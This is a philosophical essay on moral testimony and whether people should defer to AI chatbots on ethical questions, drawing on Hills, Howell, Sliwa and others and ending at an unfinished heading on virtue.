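# Moral testimony and deferring to AI on ethical questions

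## What moral testimony is, and why asking an AI raises the question

Moral testimony is a statement that a moral claim is true, made so that others will believe it. A friend who sincerely tells you that eating fish is wrong is giving moral testimony. Philosophers have argued since around 2000 about whether an adult should accept such a claim simply because a trustworthy person made it. The question is now a practical one too, because anyone can ask a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, a moral question and get an answer in seconds.

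Suppose that Ruth, who has eaten fish all her life, asks a chatbot whether fish feel pain and whether it is wrong to eat them. The chatbot answers yes to both and gives no reasons. If Ruth has reason to think the chatbot is reliable, few people would find it strange that she believes the first answer. But it would be odd for her to tell her family that eating fish is wrong and, when they ask why, to reply that the chatbot said so.

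The pair of questions follows an example in Hills's *Moral Testimony* (2013), which contrasts trusting a friend about whether animals can suffer with trusting her about whether it is acceptable to eat meat. Hills calls a verdict of the second sort, given without reasons, pure moral testimony. She asks why accepting it should seem odd when a person could gain knowledge by doing so.

Even the factual answer should be treated with some care. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that on expert matters a user should add an AI's output to her own evidence rather than replace that evidence with it, partly because AI systems are opaque and give few signs when they fail. But that caution applies equally to fish biology and tax law, so it doesn't explain why the second answer bothers people more than the first.

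### Deferring and taking advice

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, describes deferring as forming and sustaining a belief because someone else believes it. Suppose the chatbot gives Ruth a reason, say that fish can suffer and that she has plenty of other things to eat, and she finds it convincing. She is not deferring, because the reason now sustains her belief, even though the chatbot prompted it. Fileva (2022) remarks in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* that a listener who has grasped the reasons can keep her belief even if the speaker later has a change of mind. So one test is whether Ruth would drop her belief if the chatbot reversed its answer tomorrow. If she would, she is deferring.

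Howell's definition does not require a second person. He imagines an amnesiac who discovers what he used to believe. If the man learns that he once believed his wife's name was Lanie, he should probably believe it again, but readopting the belief that abortion is wrong just because he once held it seems problematic. Nobody is manipulating him in either case, so fear of dishonest advisers cannot fully explain the unease. The definition is harder to apply to an AI, because it is unclear whether a chatbot believes anything, and philosophers dispute whether its output can count as testimony. A slightly wider definition of moral deference, as believing a moral claim because someone or something else holds or states it, covers Ruth either way.

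Taking advice is supposed to differ from deferring to testimony. In an earlier paper, Hills described someone who takes advice as scrutinising what she hears, accepting or rejecting it on its merits, and using it to guide her own thinking. Hardly anyone objects to that. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, doubts this distinction. She imagines a trusted doctor who recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache. The patient should scrutinise that recommendation, so ordinary testimony calls for scrutiny too. People also often ask for advice precisely so they can stop deliberating. Sliwa therefore sees advice as just testimony about what to do.

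She is right that the amount of thinking does not distinguish deference from taking advice, but the basis of the belief still does. A patient who checks that the doctor is sober and the remedy is not absurd has grounds to trust the doctor. He still does not know how the pill works, and he believes it will help because the doctor says so. Pessimists do not object to advice when the listener has weighed the reasons for it and accepted them as her own.

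Howell also separates deferring in belief from deferring in action. He might always wear the shirt his wife recommends without forming any view about which shirt looks best. Ruth could leave fish off her shopping list for now because the chatbot called eating it wrong, yet hold no opinion herself. Howell thinks it plausible that deferring in action is harmless with shirts but not in morals, though his paper is about belief. He finds deferring in belief nearly as awkward in aesthetics as in ethics, since it would be strange for him to assert that plaid looks great on plaid if he could not see this for himself. Morality may therefore not be the only subject on which beliefs taken from others look suspect.

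### Howell's three kinds of moral deference

Not every case of moral deference looks equally bad, and Howell arranges the kinds in order of increasing trouble.

The mildest form is empirical deference. Suppose Ruth already thinks it wrong to cause pain for a meal she could easily do without. She accepts the chatbot's verdict on eating fish only because it is a more reliable source on fish research than she is. She ends up with a moral belief, but she took only the facts on trust. Howell sees no general problem with this, though he allows that when the moral stakes are terribly high, it might be irresponsible to take someone's word even for the facts.

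In derivative deference the values belong to the person who asks, and the adviser does the weighing. Howell's example is a believer who wants both to be honest and to honour his parents, and who asks a priest whether to lie when they ask if they were good parents. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, describe a proposed artificial moral advisor, an AI system that gives people guidance on moral questions, which would do the same job as the priest. The user ranks his own values, and the system recommends what to do in the light of them. Howell finds derivative deference somewhat troubling, and more so the less the person knows about where the verdict came from. A user who entered the ranking himself at least knows which values the system used. If a chatbot had inferred his values from months of conversation without mentioning it, he would not even know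 that the verdict was based on them.

Foundational deference is the most troubling kind. For example, a man who has never considered whether a fish's suffering matters asks a chatbot. He reads that it does, and so acquires a value that doesn't follow from any he already held.

Pure moral deference is deference on the moral question itself when the facts are not in doubt, and it can be derivative or foundational. The boundary between these two kinds is not entirely firm. Sliwa doubts that anyone can sharply separate learning how to apply a norm from coming to accept it. A chatbot user can also find it hard to tell what she has taken on trust. Ruth's second question could be a request for facts, for a weighing of what she already cares about, or for a new value, and she cannot tell from a one-word answer which of these she has accepted.

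### What pessimists and optimists claim

Howell defines pessimism as the view that moral deference has a flaw that deference on other matters generally lacks, and that this flaw makes moral deference worse, other things being equal. He does not say that moral deference is always wrong, or that people who defer would do better on the whole not to. Crisp, in *Moral testimony pessimism*, likewise treats the flaw as one consideration that others can outweigh.

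Sliwa argues against a principle she calls No Testimony, which holds that something is wrong with a mature moral agent relying on testimony for moral beliefs, even when the agent knows the source is reliable and trustworthy. Fileva thinks that the optimists' counterexamples mostly count against a stronger version of pessimism than pessimists need, and she replaces it with two theses. The first, Presumption, is that moral deference needs a reason in its favour each time, and the second, Asymmetry, is that no parallel presumption applies to ordinary factual or scientific matters. A diner can let a friend work out the tip merely because it is convenient, but Fileva argues that it is not acceptable to let the friend settle a moral question for that reason, because people expect one another to at least try to think such questions through first.

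Optimism is the view that moral deference is no worse in principle than other deference, and is sometimes required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* says that moral testimony is unproblematic insofar as non-moral testimony is. Because this claim is comparative, an optimist can still tell Ruth not to settle the second question on the chatbot's word. Thoughtful people disagree about eating animals, and Sliwa holds that one speaker's word is a poor guide on any controversial question, including whether a disputed Monet is genuine.

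Moderate pessimists accept many cases of deference and optimists reject some, so particular examples often fail to separate the two views. In one of Sliwa's examples, Anna, a journalist about to travel to a dangerous region, wonders whether dodging her family's questions would amount to lying. After going back and forth without reaching a decision, she asks a friend whose judgment she trusts. Sliwa presents this as unobjectionable moral deference, but Anna has already tried to work the question out, as Fileva's presumption requires. A case that would better separate the views is someone who could easily think a moral question through but defers to a reliable adviser only to save effort. Fileva would object, while an optimist would have to say either that this is fine or that the same laziness would be just as bad with a factual question.

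### No knowledge, wrong, or less than ideal

"Something is wrong with it" covers three different charges, and they would mean different things for Ruth.

One objection is that deference gives no moral knowledge, so a person who accepts a chatbot's verdict knows no more than before. Howell finds few defenders of this view in the literature he surveys. If people can know moral truths, it is hard to see why testimony could not pass that knowledge on. A weaker version says that such knowledge is hard to get because moral experts are hard to identify. Hills answers that the listener only needs someone who is right about the question at hand, not about everything. She adds that doubts about reliability apply just as much to a person's own moral judgment, so they cannot explain the thought that people ought to make up their own minds.

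The second charge is that Ruth ought not to form her belief by relying on the chatbot, even if she could come to know from it that eating fish is wrong. In her earlier paper, Hills took this view of adults who can think for themselves, calling it "unacceptable" for them to refuse to do so.

The third and weakest is that deference is less than ideal, though a person may often be right to defer. Howell compares it to using a flathead screwdriver when no Phillips is available, which can be the right thing to do even though a Phillips would be better. He suggests that someone who could not learn a moral fact any other way without a substantial burden should almost always defer, because otherwise she is likely to do something impermissible. He thinks the shortcoming is in the person rather than the act. Hills's 2013 survey reaches a similar conclusion, that trusting pure moral testimony typically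 falls short of the moral ideal but is not always unacceptable.

This last version is the easiest to defend because it is compatible with almost any example in which deferring turns out well. It also gives Ruth the least guidance, since it leaves open whether she should believe the chatbot tonight.

### The exceptions nearly everyone grants

Children may defer, and Howell says they must if they are ever to become moral agents. Adults may defer in an emergency, when time is short and inaction would be disastrous. They may also defer when they have good reason to think their own judgment is biased or badly flawed, and Hills reports wide agreement on this. Howell adds sociopaths, and Fileva adds people with severe brain damage and people who are very drunk. Whether people may defer only because the stakes are high is less settled, though Fileva is willing to grant that they may.

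Bias is the exception most likely to matter for healthy adults with time to think. Sliwa describes Susan, whose friends are playing pranks on a new girl at school. Susan cannot tell whether this is teasing or bullying, and she suspects that loyalty is clouding her view. Knowing about the bias does not remove it, and if she tries to correct for it, she may mistake harmless jokes for cruelty. She does better to ask someone with no stake in the matter. An AI could fill that role only if its answer did not depend on the judgment Susan distrusts. An advisor that follows the user's own ranking of values might repeat her bias. Landes and colleagues have a related worry that, because people tend to think their own values superior to other people's, they may readily treat a machine that shares those values as an authority.

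### When an AI objects to an instruction

Ruth sought a verdict, but an AI system may also give one to someone who never asked. For example, it may tell its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, that carrying out their instruction would be wrong.

Suppose the manager of a letting agency tells her AI system to bill departing tenants for ordinary wear on the carpets. The system declines and says the charge would be wrong. It is right, and the manager, who trusts it, believes it and drops the charge. A month later she considers billing another tenant for repainting a room that was due for repainting anyway, and she cannot tell whether the same objection applies. She accepted the correction without seeing that the fault lay in charging people for the normal ageing of a building. Moral understanding, a grasp of why a claim is true, would have let her apply the objection to the repainting,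 and Hills bases her own case for pessimism on it. Landes and colleagues add that people who follow a machine's advice without understanding it are no better off when the machine is unavailable, and may lose moral skills through lack of practice.

Another difference is that the manager, unlike Ruth, started with a view. She thought the charge was acceptable. According to Fritz, in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, a person in that position can hold her belief less confidently, suspend judgment, or adopt the opposite belief on the other party's word. Only the third is deference. Hills has argued that suspending judgment is objectionable on the same grounds, but Fritz replies that the plausible forms of pessimism give no reason to think so. If he is right, a pessimist has no grounds to object to a manager who reads "this is wrong" with no explanation, loses confidence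 and holds the bills back while she thinks. She can even withdraw the instruction, deferring in action, before she has decided what she believes.

Whether the manager gets any further depends partly on what the AI gives her to think about. Landes and colleagues compare telling a friend that it is raining with pointing at the window so that she sees for herself. An AI can object to an instruction in either way. The second requires more of the manager, who has to be willing to look and able to recognise what she sees.

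## Eleanor takes a friend's word that eating meat is wrong: the argument from understanding

The letting-agency manager had a correct verdict that she could not apply to the next case, and Hills thinks this kind of gap explains what is wrong with moral deference. Her best-known example, from the 2009 paper *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, is Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. As Sliwa quotes the case, Eleanor does not think further about these issues but talks to a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor believes it because she knows the friend is reliable and trustworthy.

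Hills has developed the argument in several papers since. Put together, it runs like this:

1. If the friend is right and reliable, Eleanor can come to know from her that eating meat is wrong.
2. To understand why it is wrong, Eleanor would have to grasp the reasons that make it wrong, and grasping them consists in having certain abilities.
3. Hearing the verdict does not normally give her those abilities.
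4. A virtuous person reaches her moral judgments by using her understanding, and her action has full moral worth only if she does it for the reasons that make it right.
5. So if Eleanor gives up meat purely on her friend's word, she does the right thing and knows that it is right, but she falls short of virtue and her action lacks full moral worth.
6. So an adult who can think the question through has strong reason to do that rather than take the verdict on trust.

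Hills concedes in the first step that Eleanor gains knowledge, so critics cannot answer the argument just by showing that one person can pass moral knowledge to another. They have attacked most of the later steps, and the last is the hardest to defend.

### What Eleanor can do after hearing the verdict

According to Hills, Eleanor understands why eating meat is wrong only if she correctly judges that it is wrong, correctly judges why (say, because modern farming is cruel to animals), and has six abilities. Her friend's word gives her the first judgment but not the second.

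| Ability | Eleanor, having heard only "eating meat is wrong" |
|---|---|
| (i) Follow someone else's explanation of why *p* | Probably yes, but she could do this before the conversation. |
| (ii) Explain why *p* in her own words | No. She can report that her friend thinks so, which is a reason to believe *p* but does not explain it. |
| (iii) Conclude that *p*, or probably *p*, from *q* | Unclear. A visit to a factory farm might lead her to the conclusion, but she has not tried to reach it this way. |
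| (iv) Draw a similar conclusion, *p′*, from a similar reason, *q′* | The verdict does not help. She cannot say whether it covers fish, or animals from farms that treat them well. |
| (v) Given *p*, find the right explanation, *q* | Unclear. She now has *p* and could look for the reason, but she might pick the wrong one. |
| (vi) Given *p′*, find the right explanation, *q′* | No better than before. If her friend added that wearing leather is wrong, she would have two verdicts and no reasons. |

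The verdict gives Eleanor no new abilities, but she may already have some of those on the list. An adult who has noticed by herself that meat raises moral issues could perhaps manage most of them after an evening's thought, but in this case Eleanor hasn't done that thinking. Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, accordingly describes the ideal as exercised understanding, which requires that the judgment come from using these abilities.

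Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, discusses a fuller version of the story at length. In this version, Eleanor's friend Mary, who has thought about vegetarianism a lot, tells her that eating meat is wrong because modern animal farming is cruel. Hills grants that Eleanor now knows why it is wrong, but thinks she still cannot come to correct conclusions about fish or about animals kept in better conditions. This version is more controversial because Hills claims that Eleanor may lack understanding even after hearing the reason, whereas almost everyone would agree that she lacks it after hearing only the verdict.

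### The shopkeeper who did as he heard

Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give their customers the right change. One does so from duty, and his action has moral worth, meaning that he deserves credit for it. The other does so from self-interest, perhaps because a reputation for cheating would drive customers away, and he deserves no moral credit.

Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him that doing so is right. He may sincerely want to do what is right, but he does not act for the reasons that make it right, such as that the money belongs to the customer. Hills concludes that his action is right but not morally worthy. Eleanor is in the same position if she puts the sausages back on the shelf because of what her friend said.

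Hills's argument about virtue is similar. Philosophers usually describe virtue as responding well to moral reasons in action and feeling, and Hills adds that a person can respond well or badly in her judgments too. She imagines a man whose seriously ill friend has asked for help to die. He asks a parish priest he rightly admires whether he should help. If he trusts the priest's answer, both men know what he should do, but only the priest has responded to the reasons. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, quotes Hills's 2009 contrast between a person who is her own moral compass and one who merely has access to a compass. Eleanor has access to a compass through her friend, and a reliable chatbot would give her the same kind of access.

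Julia Markovits has challenged the claim about moral worth. As Hills reports her argument, the right thing for someone to do depends on the evidence they have. A doctor with good evidence that a medicine will work best has good reason to prescribe it, even if it has unexpected side effects. Her patient then has good reason to take it because she told him to. If he takes it for that reason and is suitably motivated, he seems to have done the right thing for the right reason. Hills replies that this makes it hard to distinguish the doctor, who responds to facts about the medicine, from the patient, who responds only to the doctor. In a moral case, Hills would say that only the adviser acts with moral worth, and she doubts that Markovits can explain the difference. But Markovits could say that the difference is in the people instead of their actions, since the adviser may be wiser even though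 both deserve credit for what they did.

Sliwa replies differently. In her example, Sam sees a child drowning, cannot decide whether the rescue is worth ruining an expensive suit, and phones a friend, who tells him to save the child. Something is badly wrong with Sam, but given his uncertainty, phoning was the right thing to do, and Sliwa thinks he deserves credit for it. If he deserves less than full credit for the rescue itself, she thinks that is because of his ignorance, not the phone call. If he had refused to call and guessed, he would have risked the child's life, even if he guessed correctly. This seems right about Sam, who could not have earned full credit anyway. It helps Eleanor less, because she could have kept thinking and chose not to.

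Sliwa later went further and rejected the fourth step. In *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, Sliwa (2016) argues that an action has moral worth when it is motivated by concern for doing right and knowledge that it is right. The person need not know why it is right. By that standard, Hills's shopkeeper can earn full credit if he cares about doing right and knows from what he heard that his action is right.

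The example is poorly suited to settling the dispute because it doesn't specify why the shopkeeper listened. He seems to deserve credit if he asked because he was anxious not to cheat anyone, but he seems merely obedient if he does whatever he is told. Readers can easily picture him as obedient and treat that as a fault in relying on testimony. Yet even the anxious shopkeeper would not know what to do if a customer overpaid by mistake and had already left. Hills's other reason for valuing understanding, that it lets people judge new cases correctly, therefore applies to him however much credit he gets for giving the right change.

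### Whether a friend can pass understanding on by telling

Hills compares moral understanding to a skill. Swimming and cycling are hard to learn from an explanation, and she thinks the six abilities, like those skills, develop through practice. She notes that Kant wanted ethics teachers to ask questions that draw out the pupil's own understanding, and rejected lectures that the pupil takes on trust. In a 2019 paper, Hills draws a similar distinction between two methods of teaching. Transmission is ordinary learning from testimony and gives second-hand knowledge, while propagation gives first-hand knowledge.

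Philip Kitcher and Peter Lipton, among others, have held that understanding why something is true is the same as knowing why it is true. If so, Mary can give Eleanor understanding by telling her in one sentence why eating meat is wrong. Hills replies that whether we call understanding a kind of knowledge matters less than whether the abilities it involves can be passed on as easily as ordinary information. She points out that even those who classify know-how as a kind of factual knowledge accept that it is hard to pass on by testimony. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, objects to the comparison with know-how, arguing that abilities such as constructing explanations and answering questions belong to ordinary knowledge and are not practical skills like swimming. The intuition that something is wrong with deferring is also weaker when Mary gives a reason than when she gives only a verdict. Jones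 and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, find it much less clear that there is a problem when someone accepts on another's word that an act is wrong because it is unjust.

To show that understanding and knowledge are separate states, Hills describes a class that has received very inaccurate history textbooks. By chance, one pupil has the only accurate copy. She reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and concludes that he was evil. Hills says the pupil understands why he was evil but does not know why, because she could easily have been given an inaccurate book.

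Sliwa answers that the pupil has shown a general capacity for moral understanding, but that someone can use a capacity and reach a true belief without exercising the capacity successfully. Someone who looks at an apple-shaped box may believe there is an apple in front of her, and be right because the box happens to contain one. She has used her eyesight and her belief is true, yet she has not seen an apple. Sliwa adds that it sounds contradictory to say "I understand why Stalin was evil, and I don't know why Stalin was evil." Hills calls such sentences merely unusual, but a sentence about the queen wearing a hat made of pickles is also unusual, and it doesn't sound contradictory. Sliwa also cites experiments by Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, who found no evidence that people attribute understanding more readily than knowledge in cases of luck. Sliwa's argument is the stronger one here,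 but it shows only that understanding requires knowledge. Hills could accept that and still hold that understanding requires something more.

Sliwa argues that understanding requires only more knowledge. A person understands why *p* when she knows enough about why *p*, and how much she knows depends on which possibilities she can tell apart. Mary knows whether the cruelty lies in crowded stalls, in separating animals from their young or in the manner of slaughter, while Eleanor knows only that farming is cruel in some way. How much a person must know to understand depends on the context, much as a drawer can count as empty although it is full of air. Riaz, who also treats moral understanding as a kind of moral knowledge, thinks that Mr Knightley in Jane Austen's *Emma* would need a more theoretical grasp of why Emma acted wrongly in a discussion of moral philosophy.

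If Eleanor lacks only knowledge, Mary might be able to supply it by talking for longer. Stephen Grimm argues that this cannot work in general, because a student can accept every line of a proof on her teacher's word and still not see how the conclusion follows. Sliwa replies that accepting a sentence as true is not the same as learning everything the speaker knows by it. If two people hear that a friend died of small cell carcinoma, and only one is a doctor, the doctor learns far more. So one remark from Mary may teach Eleanor little, but Sliwa thinks that many conversations over several weeks could bring her to understand. The dispute matters for AI because a chatbot will keep answering for as long as Eleanor keeps asking. On Sliwa's view, its answers could eventually give her understanding, whereas on Hills's view she also has to practise reaching conclusions herself.

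Sliwa's example of Samir challenges the claim that understanding requires practice. Samir distrusts his best friend's new boyfriend and is unsure whether to say so. He sees why honesty matters and why the friendship might suffer, but he cannot weigh the two. He asks someone whose judgment he trusts, and she tells him that the reasons for telling the truth are weightier. Sliwa says that Samir now understands why he should speak, though someone else did the weighing. Yasmin, by contrast, inferred for herself that eating meat is wrong from a half-remembered documentary, but knows too little to understand why. Yasmin's case is convincing, but Samir's is less so, because he might be just as stuck if the boyfriend were slightly less worrying, and testing for ability (iv) is meant to reveal that.

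Sliwa has a stronger objection to the list of abilities itself. Julie is honest and kind and responds to the morally relevant features of her situation, but when someone asks her to explain a judgment, she shrugs and says it's just the right thing to do. She fails ability (ii), and probably (v), yet it would be strange to deny that she understands right and wrong. George Orwell, watching a condemned man in Burma step around a puddle on the way to the gallows, suddenly saw what was wrong with killing him, without reasoning his way there. Sliwa therefore defines the capacity for moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong, whether by reasoning, perception, feeling or testimony. In *Is moral understanding a kind of moral vision?*, Hills (2024) calls it promising to identify moral understanding with moral perception, which would fit Orwell's case better than a list of explanatory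 abilities does.

Sliwa argues that to learn from moral testimony, people need enough moral competence to recognise an honest and sensible adviser, as well as the relevant concepts. Someone who has never come across the idea of ableism and is told only that a remark was ableist may learn little more than that the speaker is criticising it. On her view, testimony can only extend the understanding people already have. So Sliwa and Hills describe Eleanor in much the same way when she has heard only the bare verdict, but they differ over what would improve her position. *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity* (2020) recommends that philosophers stop using the question of whether testimony can transmit understanding to support their favourite account of understanding.

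### Testimony that relies on what the listener already grasps

Boyd, in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, accepts that moral worth requires understanding but argues that testimony can supply it. Boyd calls testimony cooperative when the listener's existing grasp of related matters contributes significantly to the understanding they gain. Neither party has to intend this, and no discussion is needed. The speaker says that *p* because *q*, and the listener, who trusts the speaker and already grasps why some closely related claim is true, connects the new information to what they already understand.

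In one of Boyd's examples, Sascha thinks it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures, and can say why, but doesn't know that cuttlefish are intelligent. When he orders cuttlefish, his sister tells him that he shouldn't eat them because they are really smart. He plausibly comes to understand why he shouldn't, but he lacked a fact about cuttlefish, and few pessimists object to taking facts on trust. A better test is the example of Sarah, a child who knows that hitting her sister is wrong because it hurts her, but hasn't considered that her brother suffers too. When she hits him, her mother tells her that this is just as wrong.

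Boyd argues that the mother's words justify Sarah's new understanding and do not merely trigger it. If Sarah stopped trusting her mother's moral advice, Boyd says, she would give up the belief about her brother and so lose the understanding too. But if Sarah has seen that hitting hurts her brother as it hurts her sister, she has no need to give up the belief. If her belief does depend on trusting her mother, it looks like deference, by the same test that applied to Ruth and her chatbot. Boyd's examples may therefore show testimony prompting understanding rather than justifying it, which Hills can accept.

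They do explain why the same sentence can help one listener and not another. If Eleanor already thinks it wrong to make a dog suffer for a trivial pleasure, Mary's remark about cruel farming may be all she needs. Similarly, if the letting agent's AI had said that the repainting charge was wrong for the same reason as the carpet charge, that would have helped the manager only if she already understood why the carpet charge was wrong.

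Another response is Callahan's revised account, on which understanding includes feeling and motivation as well as an intellectual grasp of reasons. On this account, Eleanor could pass all six tests and still not understand, if the thought of the farms doesn't move her. Slome (2021), in *Moral Testimony and Re-Conceived Understanding*, disputes Callahan's claim that this explains the trouble with deference better than the traditional accounts do. Callahan's account does help explain why being told is so often not enough, since a friend can describe a slaughterhouse accurately without making Eleanor care. But it also moves much of the fault from her grasp of reasons to her character. Howell, who has counterexamples to Hills's account, thinks the fault belongs there.

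### Why turn down knowledge?

Suppose Eleanor doesn't rely on her friend's verdict and thinks the matter through herself. If the friend is reliable, she is ignoring good evidence, which seems irrational. She might have moral reasons for doing so, but moral reasons seem like the wrong kind of reason for deciding what to believe, much as a cash prize is the wrong kind of reason to believe that the earth is flat.

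Hills replies that ordinary beliefs aim at knowledge, so they should respond to all the evidence, including testimony, but a moral judgment can aim instead at exercising understanding. She coins the word "ulief" for such a judgment, which should respond to the reasons why a claim is true. For example, a rise in sales tax might be unjust because it falls most heavily on the poor, but not because a reliable person calls it unjust. So Eleanor can decline her friend's verdict without being irrational, because she can exercise her understanding only by making up her own mind.

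Hills uses the distinction to interpret Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which 65 per cent of participants kept giving what they thought were electric shocks, up to 450 volts, because an experimenter ordered them to continue. On her reading, they believed on the experimenter's authority that continuing was acceptable, but the screams from the next room gave them an alief that it was wrong. This could explain why so many hesitated and protested but carried on. Hills offers this as one of several interpretations, and an ordinary conflict of beliefs would explain the hesitation too. The experimenter was also a bad guide, so the case illustrates the danger of trusting the wrong person more than any drawback of deferring to a reliable one.

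The 2013 blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* raises a simpler difficulty for the last step of Hills's argument. If Eleanor does not yet understand why eating meat is wrong, she has no understanding to lose by believing her friend. If she does understand, her friend's agreement may stop her from talking herself out of a correct view. So although the value of understanding gives her a reason to seek more than her friend's verdict, it gives her no reason to reject that verdict.

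Hills begins to answer this objection in her 2015 paper. She thinks it is difficult, though perhaps not impossible, to exercise understanding on a question when one already believes an answer, and that a person usually has to reopen the question first by suspending judgment. Some people probably do lose interest once they have an answer, but mathematics students look for proofs of theorems they already know to be true, and knowing the result often helps them. Hills's own list of abilities supports this point, since ability (v) is the ability to find the explanation when given the conclusion. Eleanor could likewise believe her friend and then work out why eating meat is wrong. The objection defeats a general rule against accepting moral testimony, but leaves Hills with the more modest claim that Eleanor should not stop at believing her friend.

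### People who are not fully virtuous

Hills does not think everyone should behave as a fully virtuous person would. A temperate person, for example, has one glass of wine and stops. Some people who lack temperance should try to do the same, because they will manage it and come closer to the virtue, but others should not try, because they will fail. Likewise, some people with imperfect moral understanding should use what they have, perhaps with a virtuous person's advice, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do and then do it. Her 2015 paper includes in this second group people who lack the relevant experience or are not very good at weighing values, if they are in no position to get or appreciate advice.

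People then have to work out which group they are in, and those with poor moral judgment may be bad at this. They may be no better at choosing whom to trust. This is a particular problem with AI systems, which can sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong.

Eleanor does not seem to need to do as others say. She noticed the moral problem with meat on her own, and she has a trustworthy friend who is willing to talk about it. She can stop buying meat for now because her friend says eating it is wrong, and ask her friend why.

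## Google Morals, an app that is always right: the argument from character

Eleanor's friend might be wrong about meat, however trustworthy she is. Howell removes that possibility by imagining that Google, whose maps already get him around New York, releases Google Morals, an app that correctly answers the moral questions users type in. He would no longer have to weigh a steak against an animal's suffering, or agonise over pushing one man in front of a trolley to save five others. Howell sees nothing wrong with depending on a phone for directions, but depending on one for moral beliefs seems to him a bad way to live, and he wants to know why.

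He assumes that there are objective moral truths and that people can know them. In the cleanest version of the story, the app always reports these truths correctly and its users know that it does.

### What the assumption of reliability does

An obvious objection to taking moral advice from a machine is that the machine may be wrong, but this doesn't apply to Google Morals, which is always right. So if something still seems wrong with a person who relies on it, unreliability cannot be the whole explanation. Unreliability could still be most of what is wrong with relying on a real system, and how to show that a real system is reliable is a separate problem.

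Howell also argues for this conclusion without the app. Some philosophers think moral testimony is especially risky because the stakes are high, because advisers have motives to manipulate, or because people disagree so much. He replies that some moral questions are trivial, such as whether it is wrong to burp at the table, while some factual ones are matters of life and death, such as whether the rivets in an aeroplane's wing will hold. To rule out manipulation, he imagines a brain scanner that reveals what someone thinks about a moral question, giving them no chance to lie. Adopting their belief still seems no better than taking their word for it. As for disagreement, almost everyone thinks it is wrong to torture people for fun, but a man who believed this only on someone's word would seem worse than one who deferred on a controversial matter.

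Even when a story stipulates that an app is reliable, it can be hard for readers to judge the story as if it were. Mark Heller suggested to Howell that people look down on someone who defers because they themselves know how much disagreement there is and cannot tell who the experts are. Howell thinks deferring still seems wrong when the story rules this out, but that is hard to confirm by introspection. Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, describes a study by James Andow, whose participants were less likely to count a moral belief as knowledge if it came from testimony than from first-hand experience, but made no such distinction for descriptive beliefs. Andow found some sign that people trust moral testimony less because they expect more disagreement and deception about morals. Some of the unease about Google Morals may therefore be readers' ordinary distrust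 of moral testimony. Howell's argument requires only that some unease remain once that distrust is set aside.

### Sam, Urkel, Alastair, Ursula and Gary

Howell tests the rival explanations on five invented characters.

Sam has written two excellent dissertations. One defends utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, and the other defends deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good. He has to decide whether to take the organs of a healthy man, Harold, to save five people. He asks Google Morals which theory is true. It answers "utilitarianism", so he concludes that he should take the organs. If utilitarianism is true, Sam knows what to do and can explain why at length. Howell thinks Sam would pass Hills's tests for understanding as well as anyone, but something still seems wrong with him.

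Urkel knows as much theory as Sam but has no moral intuitions, so no case ever strikes him as wrong. He asks the app whether needless pain is bad and whether to hang an innocent man to prevent a riot, and then reasons flawlessly from the answers. He can explain every judgment except the most basic ones. Howell points out that everyone's explanations end somewhere. Urkel differs from other people because his end in an answer from the app rather than in something he can see for himself.

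Alastair doesn't use the app. He is a skilled ethicist with strong intuitions who can defend his views against anyone, but he has made a subtle error and some of his conclusions are false. Since nobody can understand why a false claim is true, he lacks understanding on points where Sam and Urkel have it. Ursula has no theories, struggles to follow sophisticated explanations, and lets others give the reasons for what she does. But she reliably does the right thing, feels as she should, and gives other people good advice. Howell finds her admirable even though she fails most of Hills's tests.

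On this reading, Sam and Urkel have understanding and still share the fault of people who defer, while Alastair and Ursula lack understanding but seem better in an important way. If so, the fault cannot simply be a lack of understanding. Sam's case supports this least. He can show that utilitarianism requires taking Harold's organs, but he cannot see why utilitarianism is right and deontology wrong, and the decision depends on that. Hills could reasonably say that Sam doesn't understand why he should take the organs. Ursula is much like Julie, the kind and honest woman in Sliwa's example who cannot explain her judgments, and Sliwa thinks Julie does understand right and wrong. So a defender of understanding could accept Ursula's case and give up only the list of abilities. Urkel is harder to explain away, because he could pass every test of reasoning and still never be troubled by cruelty.

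Gary has moral intuitions but doesn't trust them. He lacks the patience for moral theory and fears that studying it would leave him like Alastair, sophisticated but wrong. So whenever he faces a moral question, he asks Google Morals and follows its answer. Howell admits that nobody could do this every time, because deciding to consult the app is itself a moral decision. Howell uses Gary's case to argue against one further explanation of the unease, and the case is also useful for testing two others.

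It is not clear that Gary has given up his autonomy, because he chose freely to consult the app and can ignore what it tells him. He depends on it, but everyone's actions depend on things outside them, and Howell argues that if this were enough to destroy autonomy, nobody would have any. Fileva adds that people often rely on gut feelings they cannot explain, which is also a kind of deferring, and that hardly anyone objects to this.

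Gary might instead be acting for the wrong reasons. Howell imagines that Sally and Bobby both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, while Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong, even though she learned that from the priest. Gary could be like Sally. This reply works only if "because lying is wrong" is a good enough reason, which Sliwa would accept and Hills would deny, as they do in the case of the shopkeeper.

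The remaining suggestion is that Gary isn't doing his job. A patient would worry if her surgeon arrived with a textbook, even if he used it flawlessly, and a physicist shouldn't adopt a colleague's answer in her own field without checking it. Perhaps working out moral questions is every adult's job in the same way. Howell finds this tempting but asks why this job, unlike others, can't be handed over. Everyone also has a body to look after, and people happily let doctors tell them how to do it. A surgeon who doubts his competence can also resign, and nobody would then have a complaint against him. Gary could say that he never signed up to be a moral thinker and that, since he is bad at it, the responsible thing is to make sure he acts correctly. People would still feel that something was wrong with him, and the comparison with jobs doesn't explain why.

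### Virtue as a fit between belief, feeling and motive

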